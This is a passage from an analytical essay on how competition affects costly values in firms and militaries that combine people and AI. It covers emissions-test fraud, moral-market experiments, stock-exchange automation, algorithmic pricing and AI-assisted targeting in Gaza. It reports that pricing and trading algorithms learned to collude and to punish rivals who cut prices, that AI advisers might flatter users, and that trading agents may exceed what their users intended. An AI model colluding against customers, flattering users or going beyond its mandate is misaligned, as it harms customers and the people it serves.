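He argues from examples, and Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) dispute part of his argument on theoretical grounds in *The Morality of Markets*. They find that intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who judge their actions by the consequences, except that highly ethical suppliers and non-profits may lower their standards. A hybrid with a value that puts it at a disadvantage has often chosen to do more than its rivals, so this exception may be more relevant to it than the general finding.

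### Garages that pass dirty cars

In New York State, private garages test cars for emissions at a fixed price. They can't attract customers by charging less, but they can by passing cars that should fail. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010 to see whether garages with more competitors nearby were more lenient.

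On average, 93 per cent of cars passed. Among cars of the same model and similar age and mileage in the same area, each additional facility within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, enough to pass slightly more than one in a hundred of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first nearby competitor had a considerably larger effect than later ones. Garages had good reason to please drivers, because failing a car made its owner 11 per cent less likely to return the next year, and a regular customer's repairs can be worth far more than the test.

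Areas with many garages might differ in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs of cheating. Facilities that tested only their own fleets, such as those of city governments, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition also did not make garages more lenient toward owners of luxury cars, who rarely switch garages.

The most telling test compared older and newer cars, because the rules made cheating easier on the older ones. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the car's stored fault codes, but the car's computer then reports that its self-checks are unfinished. Inspectors could accept two unfinished checks on cars from 2000 or earlier, but only one on newer cars. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Newer cars also fail less often, so there are fewer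 failures to hide, but the result suggests that a fairly small change in the rules can remove most of the effect of competition.

New garages responded to competition more strongly than established ones. Bennett and colleagues see leniency as a way of breaking into a market in which 40 per cent of entrants close within a year. But with no competitors nearby, entrants' pass rate was 0.96 percentage points lower than that of established garages, and each competitor narrowed the difference by 0.22 points. Entrants would therefore be more lenient than established garages only if they had five or more competitors nearby, and the average number was 1.6.

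The study is strong evidence that competition can worsen conduct, but the effect of each extra competitor is small compared with the cheating that happens anyway. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20 to 50 per cent of cars that should have failed.

Research on corporate misconduct more generally points the other way. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarises work by Jie Chen and three other finance researchers, who found less misconduct at firms facing a greater threat from competitors. Misconduct also fell in industries after large tariff cuts suddenly exposed them to foreign rivals. Firms that misbehaved went on to do worse in their markets, but only if they faced competition. Firms under competitive pressure also spent more on safety and had lower injury rates.

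Studies like this can count only the misconduct that comes to light, and a firm under pressure may just hide it better. But the two findings are compatible. Customers who learn that a firm has cheated can punish it only if they can go to another firm, and the drivers in New York used that same freedom to find a garage that would cheat for them.

### The price of a mouse

Experiments can show whether markets change people's own willingness to do harm. In the best-known experiment, Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013) offered participants in Bonn a choice between receiving €10 and saving a laboratory mouse. The mice were surplus animals that would otherwise have died, and the experimenters bought and cared for those that participants saved. When people decided alone, 45.9 per cent took the money. In a market version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they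 agreed. In this version, 72.2 per cent of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. When seven buyers faced nine sellers, the figure was about 76 per cent, and the average price for a mouse fell to €5.10, according to The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013). Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, reply that the experiment shows the reverse. Shoppers usually face a fixed price and decide alone whether to pay it, as the first group did, whereas bargaining over a known sum is rare in real markets. They also point out that about the same share of mice died in both settings, 45.9 per cent when people decided alone and 47.7 per cent when pairs bargained. Falk and Szech answered that, because two people had to agree in the market, only about 21 per cent of mice (0.459 × 0.459) should have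 died there if people's morals had stayed the same. Breyer and Weimann call this a miscalculation, because someone who would accept €4 can make a deal with someone who insists on €15.

Their other objection, which proved more damaging, was that people who decided alone chose once, while those in the market played ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of the market from the effect of repetition. Their participants could take a share of 20 Swiss francs or let the experimenters donate 60 francs, enough for surgery on a leprosy patient in India. The table shows the percentage who would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

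| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2 | 69.4 |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8 | 74.5 |

The market made no significant difference when the number of rounds was the same. Repeating the decision had a large effect, partly because Bartling and colleagues followed Falk and Szech in classifying people by the lowest price they would accept in any of the ten rounds. Classifying people by their median price instead lowered the ten-round figures to about 57 per cent in both settings, still well above the one-round figures.

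About 40 per cent of those who decided alone ten times never changed their price, and they were no more willing to take the money than people who chose once. The rest held to a higher standard in some rounds than in others. One lapse may not matter much for a person, but a firm that automates a decision can turn a lapse into a rule. A manager who weakens the hearings in a bad month changes how the software handles every later case.

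### Someone else would do it

In all these markets, a trader who refused a deal could prevent some harm, but in real markets another seller often makes the sale instead. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, tested how much this matters by letting people make trades that cancelled donations for measles vaccines. When each person could trade only one unit, 16 per cent tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively large harm. When everyone could trade three units in a market three times the size, 32 per cent did. When any one trader could supply the whole market, 83 per cent did, and total trade was about what perfectly selfish people would have produced.

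Ziegler and colleagues found that the result came mainly from ordinary traders deciding that refusing was pointless, rather than from a few unscrupulous traders taking over the market. Trade was just as heavy in groups made up only of people with middling moral preferences, and traders became more active when they learned that others were likely to be active. People considered the trades about equally inappropriate in all three markets. They kept their moral standard but stopped acting on it, as the loan officers did when their bank ended the hearings.

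This experiment is the most worrying for hybrids because software brings real markets closer to the third condition. A bank's refusal to cut corners has some effect if its rivals need a year to hire enough staff to take its customers. If a rival can serve all those customers by running more copies of the same AI, the bank's managers can tell themselves that refusing protects nobody.

### Forty-five answers to one question

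The result of a single experiment may depend more on its design than on competition. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, therefore asked independent teams to each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They received 95 designs, ran 45 chosen at random, and divided 18,123 participants among them.

In one experiment, people reported how many puzzles they had solved, and those who competed earned a bonus for reporting more than a rival. In another, some participants first competed for a £10 prize, and then everyone decided how much of 50p to give to charity. In a third, researchers awarded symbolic medals and then let players raise or lower each other's earnings.

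Overall, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.09 of a standard deviation. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a random person from the competing group would behave worse than a random person from the other group about 52 times in 100. The effect varied across designs far more than chance would explain. The true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.17, which implies that competition would improve behaviour in nearly a third of such experiments.

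Huber and colleagues could not find why results differed between the experimental designs. Whether bad behaviour helped people win did not clearly matter, although there were too few designs to rule this out. The half of the designs that other teams rated as better gave no clear evidence of harm. The participants were also strangers playing online for small sums, and none of them could go bankrupt. The study is good evidence against the idea that competing reliably corrupts people, but much weaker evidence about what a manager does when honesty might put the firm out of business.

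### What customers can see and will pay for

Much of the disagreement between these studies is easier to understand if we ask who notices when a firm drops a value, and whether they mind. Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao (2015) ran a laboratory market where firms could make a product cheaply by harming a third party, or pay more to avoid the harm. Many Swiss consumers kept paying extra for the harmless version, even when sellers competed harder. Ziegler and colleagues add that fair and unfair products existed side by side, and that the Swiss participants chose fairly about 14 percentage points more often outside a market. Competition weakened the value somewhat but did not eliminate it, because enough people were willing to pay for it.

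Customers may keep buying from a company even when they can see the harm it does. *Is competition always the hero?*, an opinion piece by Nguyen (2026), describes how the clothing company SHEIN kept growing despite widely reported criticism of its labour practices and environmental impact. SHEIN reportedly made over £2 billion in Britain in 2024, 32 per cent more than the year before. Its customers could easily have known about the criticism, and many preferred the low prices.

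Nguyen's account of the Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when customers care a great deal about a firm's conduct but cannot see it. To compete with a new Airbus, Boeing fitted larger engines to an old design and added software to correct their effect on how the aircraft flew. Boeing did not tell airlines and pilots enough about the software, which helped it avoid the cost of extra training. Because airlines and passengers didn't know to ask about the software, they could not reward Boeing for being open about it.

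In the emissions tests, customers could see the breach and wanted it, while the people who breathed the exhaust had no say in which garage was used. Competition is most dangerous to a value in such cases, because the firm that abandons it gives its customers more of what they want. An AI adviser that tells people what they want to hear, or an accountant's software that approves a doubtful deduction, could gain business in the same way.

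Customers can see that human review exists but can rarely tell how good it is. A hospital can advertise that a doctor checks every scan, but the patient can't tell whether the doctor studied the image or approved the AI's answer within seconds. Competition could therefore lead hospitals to keep the doctor's sign-off while doctors review scans much less carefully. The bank's phone hearings are harder to fake because the applicant is on the line, but these applicants have been refused and pay the bank nothing.

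### Firms that can copy overnight

Older firms were protected because their practices were hard to change and hard to copy. Nelson and Winter thought that much of what a firm knows is tacit and lies in the habits of its staff, so a rival can't easily copy it. A hybrid keeps more of its practice in software and written instructions, which it can change in an afternoon, and its competitors can often buy the same model from the same supplier. In the selection model, if the share of keepers who copy droppers rises from 1 to 5 per cent a round, the two groups reach parity after about 10 rounds instead of 37.

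AI could also reduce slack by helping firms copy good methods faster. The wide gaps in productivity between firms may persist partly because these methods spread slowly. If so, AI that spreads them quickly should narrow the gaps, and prices would then leave less room for anything customers don't pay for. This is an inference from the older research, and the gaps might equally widen if some firms use AI much better than others.

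The people and AI agents inside a hybrid also compete with one another. Fresh Economic Thinking gives an example with four firms of 20 people. Two colleagues who cooperate earn 10 each. If one sabotages the other, the saboteur earns 15 and the victim nothing, and two saboteurs earn 5 each. Saboteurs therefore earn more than cooperators within any mixed firm, but firms with more cooperators earn more overall. If the worst firm closes and the best doubles in size, the number of cooperators rises from 50 of the 80 people to 65. If five cooperators in each of the two remaining mixed firms then copied their better-paid colleagues, the number would fall to 55.

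*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies the same reasoning to firms that use AI agents. It starts from the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that divides the change in a population's average trait into selection between groups and selection within them. Harré adds separate terms for selection among the people in a firm, selection among its AI agents, and the influence of each on the other. The framework is theoretical, but it describes a choice managers already make between keeping the agents with the best individual scores and keeping the teams that work best together.

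Fresh Economic Thinking reports that when the poultry breeder William Muir bred hens from the best individual layers for six generations, the resulting birds attacked and killed one another. When he instead bred from the best cages of nine hens, egg production rose by 160 per cent within a few generations.

A firm that selects its AI agents by team results may get agents that cooperate well with its staff, but this does not protect people outside the firm. For example, a garage's owner, mechanics and software would score well as a team if they worked together to pass cars that should fail emissions tests.

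## What happened to human judgement in financial trading

Stock exchanges have the longest record of people and machines making decisions together under intense competition. For most of the twentieth century, trading in each share on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) went through a specialist, a floor trader who could see more of the market than other traders and had a duty to the public. Software took over most of the specialists' work from 2006, and the exchange began to phase out the post in 2008. In the fastest parts of the market, computers now compete over millionths of a second, which is too fast for a person to approve each trade.

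### The specialist's duty and who paid for it

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American stock markets. The SEC's *In the Matter of Fleet Specialist, Inc* (2004), a settled case against one specialist firm, describes two duties of specialists. When buyers and sellers were out of balance, specialists had to trade with their own firm's money so that prices moved in small steps. The rest of the time, they had to match customers who wanted to buy with customers who wanted to sell, and could not trade ahead of either for profit.

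If a share last traded at $50 and the best remaining buyer offered only $49, a specialist might have to bid $49.90 and end up with shares that would probably be worth less an hour later. Panayides (2004), in *The Specialist's Participation in Quoted Prices and the NYSE's Price Continuity Rule*, estimated the cost of this duty to keep prices smooth from trading in 35 busy shares in late 1990 and early 1991. Specialists lost an average of $5,558 a day when the rule dictated what they did, but made $6,640 when they were free to choose.

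Specialists had to keep prices smooth, and upholding that value cost them money. They could afford it because they saw incoming orders before anyone else and profited from that position at other times.

Some specialists used their privilege but neglected their duty. On 5 November 2002, a Fleet specialist's screen showed orders to buy 1,300 shares of Johnson & Johnson and to sell 3,400. The specialist bought all 3,400 for the firm at $59.42, then seconds later sold 800 of them to the waiting buyer at $59.46, a riskless profit of $32. Matching two such orders normally took two keystrokes. Trading with each one separately usually took several more, because the specialist had to switch the software out of its default mode. The default was consistent with the specialist's duty, and the specialist chose to override it.

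The SEC (2005) put the harm to customers from such trades at more than $158 million between 1999 and 2003, and found that the exchange had failed to police them. Five firms agreed to pay about $242 million without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC (2004). Most trading in the specialists' shares still went through them in these years, which gave them enough slack to perform the duty but did not ensure that they did.

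### Competition, regulation and the end of the post

The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) shows how quickly trading in NYSE-listed shares changed.

| | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of this trading done on the NYSE itself | 79.1 per cent | 25.1 per cent |
| Average time the NYSE took to execute a small order | 10.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Trades per day, all markets | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
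| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |

Until this period, a rule protected the NYSE's human trading floor by generally barring other markets from trading at a worse price than the one displayed in New York, even though getting that price meant waiting for a person to respond. In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, which removed this protection from manual quotes. The NYSE began offering fully automatic access to its quotes in October 2006.

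Shares listed on NASDAQ, a rival exchange, provide a rough comparison. They had traded automatically, at many competing venues, for more than a decade. Technology and competition could evidently automate a market without the 2005 rule, although the SEC had also encouraged competition there with its 1996 rules. Most plausibly, competition would have automated New York eventually, and regulation first delayed the change and then let it happen quickly. Law had also helped create the competition, because Congress had called for a national system of competing markets in 1975.

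The exchange then asked to replace its specialists. It said that electronic trading had given outsiders the information that only the floor used to have, and that it no longer dominated trading in many of the shares it listed. The SEC approved the change in October 2008 (*Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing*, 2008). The new "designated market makers" lost the advance look at orders, and with it the duty to avoid trading for themselves unless the market needed it. They kept a general duty to help maintain an orderly market, and had to match the best price in the country for at least 10 per cent of the trading day, or 5 per cent in the busiest shares.

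Five per cent of a trading day is about 20 minutes, and the rule uses a monthly average, so a market maker could meet this target while staying away during the worst minutes. Investors' orders had moved to faster markets, and the exchange responded by requiring less of its own traders. Once the privilege had gone, it would have been hard to make anyone keep bearing the cost of the whole duty.

### A race that nobody finishes

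In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied what trading computers compete over. Their main example is a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York, which both track the same index of large American companies. The two prices move together over an hour but often not over a millisecond, because the Chicago price tends to move first.

When the futures price jumps, somebody in New York still has an offer to sell the fund at the old price. A fast trader who sees the jump can buy at that price before the seller withdraws the offer. The researchers call this "sniping" (Cochrane 2014).

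The firm that posted the offer can be as fast as its rivals and still lose, because the exchange handles messages one at a time. If ten equally fast firms see the price jump, one tries to cancel its offer and the other nine try to take it, so the exchange processes the cancellation first only one time in ten. Firms that post offers cover these expected losses by quoting slightly worse prices to everyone, including pension funds and private savers who take no part in the race.

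The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but it stayed just as profitable, according to the Richmond Fed's *Research Spotlight*. Competition normally shrinks an easy profit, but here faster equipment only shortened the time available and changed who won. People take roughly 200 milliseconds to react to something they see, so even in 2005 the typical opportunity had vanished before a person could press a key. A firm that required human approval in this business would lose practically every race.

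These races are hard to count from ordinary market data, which record only the winners. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead used messages sent to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. The sample covered 43 trading days in 2015 and 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. Each of the largest British shares had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, during which light travels at most three kilometres. They made up about a fifth of all trading.

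The average race was worth only about half the smallest possible price change. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races cost 0.5 basis points across all trading, or £50 for every £1 million traded. Market designs that ended the races would make it 17 per cent cheaper to trade immediately. Worldwide, about $5 billion a year is at stake in share trading alone.

Carlsmith would call this race for speed negative-sum, since the firms could divide the same profits using slower and cheaper machines, but no firm can safely slow down alone. Exchanges also have little reason to end the race, because many of them rent traders space for their servers next to the exchange's own.

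Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at a single price. Being one millisecond faster than a rival would then help a trader only when news arrived in the last millisecond of the period, about 1 per cent of the time. When several firms saw the same news in time, they would have to outbid one another, and the profit would go to the seller. This would move competition from speed to price, but computers would still do the trading.

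### Thirteen minutes in May

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reconstructs the events from records that identified each trading account. At 2.32 pm, with traders already nervous, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 index futures worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

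High-frequency traders were among the first buyers, but they hold very little for long and soon began selling. Contracts passed rapidly between traders, which raised volume and let the program sell more while keeping to 9 per cent of it. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its earlier level, so selling a fixed share of it meant selling nearly eight times as fast, even though few buyers were keeping the contracts.

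By 2.45 the futures had fallen 5.1 per cent, and the remaining orders to buy came to less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. The Chicago exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes. In the meantime, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, many of them from ordinary savers, had gone through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program that had started the fall kept selling until 2.51, while the market was rising.

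Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at each price and so moving the market to the next. This costs slower traders a little in calm conditions and speeds up the fall in prices during a rush to sell.

A human would probably have noticed that something was wrong during the 2010 crash, but even one with a specialist's duties might not have stopped it. Specialists were on the New York floor on 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent in a day, and they did not have nearly enough money to hold prices up. In 2010, human judgement was more obviously missing earlier, when somebody chose a selling program with no price limit.

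### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in installing software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that in the preceding days, a technician had copied new software to only seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders. The eighth still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused an old switch, which activated the old code on that server.

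The old code was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that the code relied on and never retested the code. It turned 212 small orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes, leaving Knight with several billion dollars' worth of stock positions it had never meant to take.

People had several chances to prevent this. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw a large position building, but their screen gave no alarm, did not show the firm's limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers then removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those too.

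Knight had humans in the loop in the sense that people were watching and could intervene, but they were far too slow to keep up with the trading. The SEC thought that a written procedure for a second person to check the installation could have prevented the event.

Such a check would have taken minutes and put Knight at almost no disadvantage to its rivals, so competition does not explain its absence very well. Haste may have contributed, because Knight was preparing for an exchange programme starting that morning. But the firm had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on test data, and responded by fixing that particular problem.

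The trading loss did damage Knight Capital as a competitor. According to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*, investors rescued Knight from bankruptcy and it later merged with Getco, a high-frequency trading company. The loss was nearly 40 times the $12m settlement. Knight's rivals therefore had a strong selfish reason to check their own software, but less reason to worry about other investors, some of whom had traded at distorted prices that morning.

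### A value or a privileged occupation?

Most investors have gained from automation. The best-known study, *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* by Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), used the NYSE's gradual introduction of automatic quotes in 2003. It found that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, mainly for shares in large companies.

Regulation also contributed to the savings. In 2001 American exchanges finished switching from prices in sixteenths of a dollar to prices in cents. Someone who buys 1,000 shares and pays half the gap between the buying and selling prices pays about $31 if the gap is a sixteenth of a dollar, and $5 if it is a cent. If the shares cost $50 each, the speed race would cost $2.50 by the London estimate. The race is wasteful, but it costs an ordinary investor only a small part of what cheaper trading has saved.

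Whether a value disappeared with the specialists depends on which of their duties is considered. Software now matches customers' orders, and it has no discretion to put its employer's account between them to make $32. The aim of matching customers fairly has outlasted the specialists, and software may serve it better than they did. This supports Carlsmith's distinction between labour and the values that direct it.

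The duty to buy when everyone else is selling has fared worse. Software could carry it out, but somebody has to bear the losses, and nobody now has the privilege that used to cover them. But the old duty applied only as far as was practicable, which the 1987 crash showed was not very far. Investors lost some protection against small, sudden price jumps, and perhaps someone they could blame.

Some human judgement on the trading floor was still useful. When Covid-19 closed the NYSE floor on 23 March 2020, the exchange's electronic trading continued. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compared affected shares with similar ones and found that the closure widened the gap between buying and selling prices and made prices less accurate. Pricing errors rose by 2 to 6 per cent, according to the UB School of Management's *Not so fast, robots*. Roesch attributes the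 floor's benefit to information passing more easily in person and to brokers' freedom to use their discretion for clients.

This evidence is better than comparing one year with another, because the floor closed for reasons unrelated to its usefulness. But trading conditions during the pandemic were extraordinary, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* describes the research on the floor's benefits as mixed. It also reports that the number of floor brokers had fallen from about 2,000 to a few hundred. The brokers who remained may have been those whose judgement earned more than it cost.

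### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Machines can also harm customers by competing too little. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market in which simple learning programs set prices for rival products. The programs learned by trial and error, could not communicate and were not told to cooperate. Their profits were typically 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to what a monopolist would earn. If profit would be £100 under competition and £150 under monopoly, that means £135 to £145.

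The programs had learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers made one program cut its price, its rival did the same, and both then gradually returned to the higher price. This resembles the forgiving tit-for-tat that Millidge recommends, except that customers pay for the cooperation. With four sellers instead of two, the programs kept a much smaller part of the extra profit. The programs also needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, in a market far simpler than most real ones.

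*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect among German petrol stations. Stations did not announce when they adopted pricing software, so the researchers inferred the dates from sudden changes in how each station set prices. Margins rose at stations that had local competitors but not at local monopolies. Where there were just two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, since software that only predicted demand better should have helped monopolies too.

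Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) extended the work to finance in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In their simulations, AI traders with private information learned to trade less aggressively and share larger profits. Sometimes they did so by punishing any trader that deviated. In other conditions, they stopped trading aggressively after a few unlucky losses, without any punishment. In both cases, market prices reflected less of the traders' private information.

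An owner who would never join a cartel could therefore charge cartel prices without knowing it. Cartel law usually requires an agreement, and these programs never make one. In this case, a hybrid needs more competition, or someone who checks what the software has learned, to treat customers fairly.

### Judgement before and after the trade

Regulators have restored some caution to these markets, mostly without requiring people to approve trades. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. It requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders that look mistaken or exceed preset limits, and the chief executive must certify the system every year. Knight was subject to the rule when it failed. Its chief executive had certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, but had not noticed that the rule required more.

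Circuit breakers stop trading after a large price move. American exchanges now pause trading in a single share if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band, and halt the whole market if the main index falls 7 per cent in a day. They halted the whole market on four days in March 2020, for 15 minutes each time. Kirilenko and colleagues favour short pauses over taxes on fast trading, because they think fast traders would pass a tax on to everyone else.

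A halt can also give people time to intervene. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange, LLC; Notice of Filing* (2008) explains that the NYSE's early electronic system had price points that worked as "speed bumps". If a price reached one, the market became an auction again, often for no more than five or ten seconds, and specialists and floor brokers could step in.

The American exchange IEX uses a different kind of speed bump, delaying incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second so that it can update certain prices before fast traders exploit them. Traders can go elsewhere, and IEX has attracted only a few per cent of American share trading. An exchange that offers protection from the race for speed can evidently survive, but IEX hasn't drawn enough business to end that race. Circuit breakers don't have this problem because they apply to every exchange at once.

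All these safeguards move human judgement away from the individual trade. People choose the limits beforehand and investigate afterwards if something goes wrong. This works best for dangers that can be expressed as a number, such as an order that is too large or a price that has fallen too far. It would be much harder to write a limit that prevents trades that are unfair to a client.

AI agents built on language models make that gap more important, because they can research investments and place orders as well as execute them. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that such agents may act without human approval or go beyond what their users intended. It suggested that firms consider where to keep a human in the loop, but created no new requirement. The market access rule still covers orders that agents send through a broker, so an agent should face the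 same limits on size and price as any other program.

These agents are far too slow to compete in races that last millionths of a second. They are better suited to choosing what to hold for days or months, where a nine-minute check by a person would add little delay. If firms drop human review of those decisions, it will probably be to save wages or because the reviewers no longer improve the results.

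## What military rivalry does to human judgement in the use of force

If rivalry erodes values that put those who hold them at a disadvantage anywhere, it should do so in armed forces. An officer who spends nine minutes checking a target may let it escape or come under fire first, while an investor who spends as long checking an AI agent's advice risks only a slightly worse price. Exchanges can halt trading when a market moves too fast, but there is no similar mechanism for halting a war, and a state that loses one may not survive.

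### Steamships off Japan

Dafoe, who now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, studied this pressure as an academic. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he argues that military and economic competition forces societies to adopt technology, contrary to the old saying that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody through it. A society can ignore an invention until a rival uses it to gain an advantage, but then it must adopt the invention or lose resources to the rival.

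Dafoe's clearest example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years and kept the samurai at the top of society. By his account, they gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. Historians dispute how far Japan really gave up firearms, but it certainly fell behind. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated their cannon, and promised to return with more ships. The shogunate fell within 15 years, and its successors set out to learn everything they could about Western industry. The sea had shielded Japan from rivals, and as Dafoe's interviewer points out, a state on the Asian steppe could not have waited so long.

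Few governments ever face a rival like Perry, because wars are rare. Dafoe thinks the pressure still reaches them through what he calls vicarious selection. Just as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing a plane, leaders can imagine how they would fare in a war and adapt before anyone is defeated. But peacetime predictions about war are less accurate than wind tunnel tests. A defence ministry has to guess what would win, so it may give up a value for an advantage that turns out to be worthless.

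The historical record supports Dafoe on adoption. Milner and Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, examined two centuries of data and found that countries adopt new technology faster when power is less concentrated in a few states. They attribute this to leaders' fear of attack or coercion. Their study measures the speed of adoption and does not examine what happens to the values of the people who use the technology.

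### Two states or twenty

The political scientist Morgan MacInnes has worked with Dafoe on that second question. In a 2024 paper quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, MacInnes and others argue that under competition, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". An invention that seems beneficial can make people worse off if it strengthens unequal states more than equal ones, because the more equal states must then copy their rivals or risk defeat.

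MacInnes presented this work at a workshop in July 2025, and Liam Patell of the Centre for the Governance of AI replied directly afterwards. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Patell used evolutionary game theory to argue that some conditions, such as having only two competing states, allow equilibria that preserve citizens' welfare. In an equilibrium, no state can gain by changing only its own policy.

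The repeated prisoner's dilemma suggests one reason why two states might behave differently from twenty. If one of two rivals cuts pensions to buy missiles, the other can do the same, leaving both poorer and no safer. Each can foresee this and hold back. With twenty states, two that hold back may both fall behind a third. But even with two states, an equilibrium that preserves welfare may exist alongside one in which both sacrifice it, and Patell's result does not guarantee that they will reach the better one. The result also fits the present world imperfectly, because although the United States and China lead in AI, many other states have armies and enemies.

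Leaders may also treat people badly for reasons unrelated to rivalry. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* argues that leaders try to maximise their resources whatever the level of outside competition, and so questions the familiar theory that wars drive states to extract more from their populations. If it is right, a harsh policy adopted during a rivalry is weak evidence that the rivalry caused it. Likewise, if an army stops checking its targets carefully during a rivalry, the rivalry may not be the cause.

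### How the pressure reaches a targeting team

Before a planned strike, a targeting team gathers intelligence, confirms that the target is military, estimates the harm to civilians and seeks approval. AI can greatly speed up intelligence gathering and so lengthen the list of proposed targets. The team then has less time to check each one unless the army hires more people.

Ten officers on a 12-hour shift have 7,200 minutes between them to review proposed strikes. They can spend two hours on each of 60 proposals, 12 minutes on each of 600, or 72 seconds on each of 6,000. Drugs that kept the officers alert for longer would barely help against a hundredfold increase. The review can stay in place, with a human in the loop for every strike, even as the time for each decision shrinks.

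Mistaken strikes can increase faster than the number of proposed targets if the total time for checking them stays the same. Suppose one proposal in a hundred is really a civilian site, and that a two-hour check catches 80 per cent of these errors while a 12-minute check catches 20 per cent. A list of 60 contains 0.6 errors on average, and with two hours for each proposal, reviewers miss 0.12 of them. A list of 600 contains six errors on average, and with only 12 minutes for each proposal, reviewers miss 4.8, which is 40 times as many.

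In some fights the enemy determines how much time there is to decide. A missile that skims the sea at 300 metres a second may come into view only 30 kilometres away, which leaves a ship's crew 100 seconds to respond. Navies therefore have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. Rivalry drives this choice, because a navy that insisted on careful human approval of each shot would lose ships. By contrast, a headquarters or a barracks will still be there tomorrow, so an attacker who rushes the check on a building is usually following its own timetable.

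### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Aviv Kochavi, who led Israel's armed forces until January 2023, said that the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that an AI system could now produce 100 a day. That would be about 730 times the earlier rate.

The best-known account of what this did to human review comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, writing in +972 Magazine in April 2024. Six unnamed intelligence officers told him that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Officers also said the army had checked a sample and knew Lavender was wrong about one time in ten.

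The army rejected this description, saying that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict over what Lavender is, but less over the checks, because a hurried officer can complete a required independent examination in 20 seconds. That figure is an officer's recollection, not a measured average.

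At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At an hour each, the same list would occupy a little over 200 people for a month. That is a substantial commitment of staff, but Israel had called up some 300,000 reservists. If the officers' account is accurate, the army had enough people to check the names much more carefully and chose not to.

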